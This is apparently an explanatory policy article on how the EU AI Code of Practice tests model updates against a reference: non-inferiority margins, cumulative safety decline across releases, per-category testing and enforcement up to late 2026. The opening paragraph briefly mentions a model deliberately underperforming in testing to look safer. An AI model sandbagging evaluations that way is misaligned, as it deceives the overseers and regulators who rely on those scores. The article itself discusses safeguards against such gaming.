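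A new model could also look safer than it is if its developer doesn't bring out its full abilities in testing, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Either would lower its score. The Code requires developers to minimise both problems in the evaluations for a full assessment.

### Ten small losses

Losses within a non-inferiority margin can add up over many updates, as they can with the tolerance in Balachandran's procedure. If ten releases each raise the failure rate by one percentage point, a rate that started at 5% ends at 15%, although every release was within a two-point margin of the one before. Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". A series of slightly worse drugs, each tested only against the previous one, could end with a drug that is no better than placebo.

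Ordinary significance tests between consecutive releases provide little protection either. If the developer compares each release with its predecessor on 200 new prompts per version, there is about a 58% chance that none of the ten comparisons shows a significant increase. A single comparison of the last release with the original, also on 200 prompts per version, has about a 92% chance of showing one.

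The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference. If the reference has a failure rate of 5% and the margin is two percentage points, a version with a true failure rate of 7% or more has at most a 2.5% chance of passing each test. The developer has to keep the reference model available so that it can answer new prompts and the same grader can mark both sets of responses.

But an old reference can become too lenient. If later versions reduce the failure rate to 2%, a reference at 5% would still allow it to rise to almost 7%. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each release with the one before it, or by replacing the reference whenever a clearly safer version is available.

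The Code only partly provides a fixed reference. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. A model released under the lighter rule has skipped parts of that assessment, so on the most natural reading it can't serve as the reference for the next one. A developer releasing ten such models in a row would then have to compare each with a model that met one of these two conditions, rather than with the previous release.

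However, the developer chooses the reference model and can adopt a newer one after each full assessment. That assessment determines whether the new model's risks are acceptable under the developer's own criteria, not whether they are as low as before. Safety could therefore decline from one full assessment to the next, until the risks reach the limit of what the developer considers acceptable. If a model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the testing it skipped.

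### One test overall or one in each category

The Code compares models on each systemic risk separately and requires every relevant benchmark score to be no higher than the reference model's. Better results on cyberattacks therefore cannot offset worse results on biological weapons. This is a strength of the rule, because a model with a severe regression can pass a non-inferiority test on an average. If self-harm is one of ten equally large categories and its failure rate rises from 5% to 24% while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 1.9 points. A large enough test with a two-point margin would then show the new version to be non-inferior.

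Requiring a separate pass in each category takes many more prompts than testing the average. A developer doesn't need the Bonferroni correction, because an unsafe version has to pass every test, including the one for the category where it got worse. But a safe version has to pass them all too, and with ten independent tests at 80% power, an unchanged version does so only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,750 prompts per category, or 37,500 per version, compared with 1,860 for a single test of the average.

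The test needs considerably fewer prompts if the margin depends on how serious the harm is. With a margin of two points for self-harm and five for each of the nine other categories, the total is about 9,150 prompts. Many small updates could share a fixed set of prompts and an automatic grader, so the main cost after the first test would be computing. But reusing the prompts creates a risk that developers will train or select models to do well on those particular prompts.

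A lighter rule can therefore save outside experts' time while still requiring a large automated comparison. The two kinds of testing find different problems, so a developer might reasonably skip a month of expert work on a minor update, but it would still need to run the comparison that justifies doing so.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The clause appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Code will be reviewed at least every two years and that the AI Office can issue guidance in the meantime. Two Commission publications from October 2026 deal with other parts of the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interprets the commitment on who manages risk within a company. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how to judge outside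 evaluators' qualifications and independence, which matters only when the lighter rule still requires them.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents.

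Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations. They say the EU should be able to verify evaluation results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims, including what a developer counts as a conclusive evaluation.

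Setting a stated non-inferiority margin would be one such decision. Developers that use the lighter rule must already explain to the AI Office how they met its conditions, and that explanation could include the margin, the number of prompts and the confidence interval for each risk. The public might not see these figures, because the same rule exempts developers from publishing a summary.
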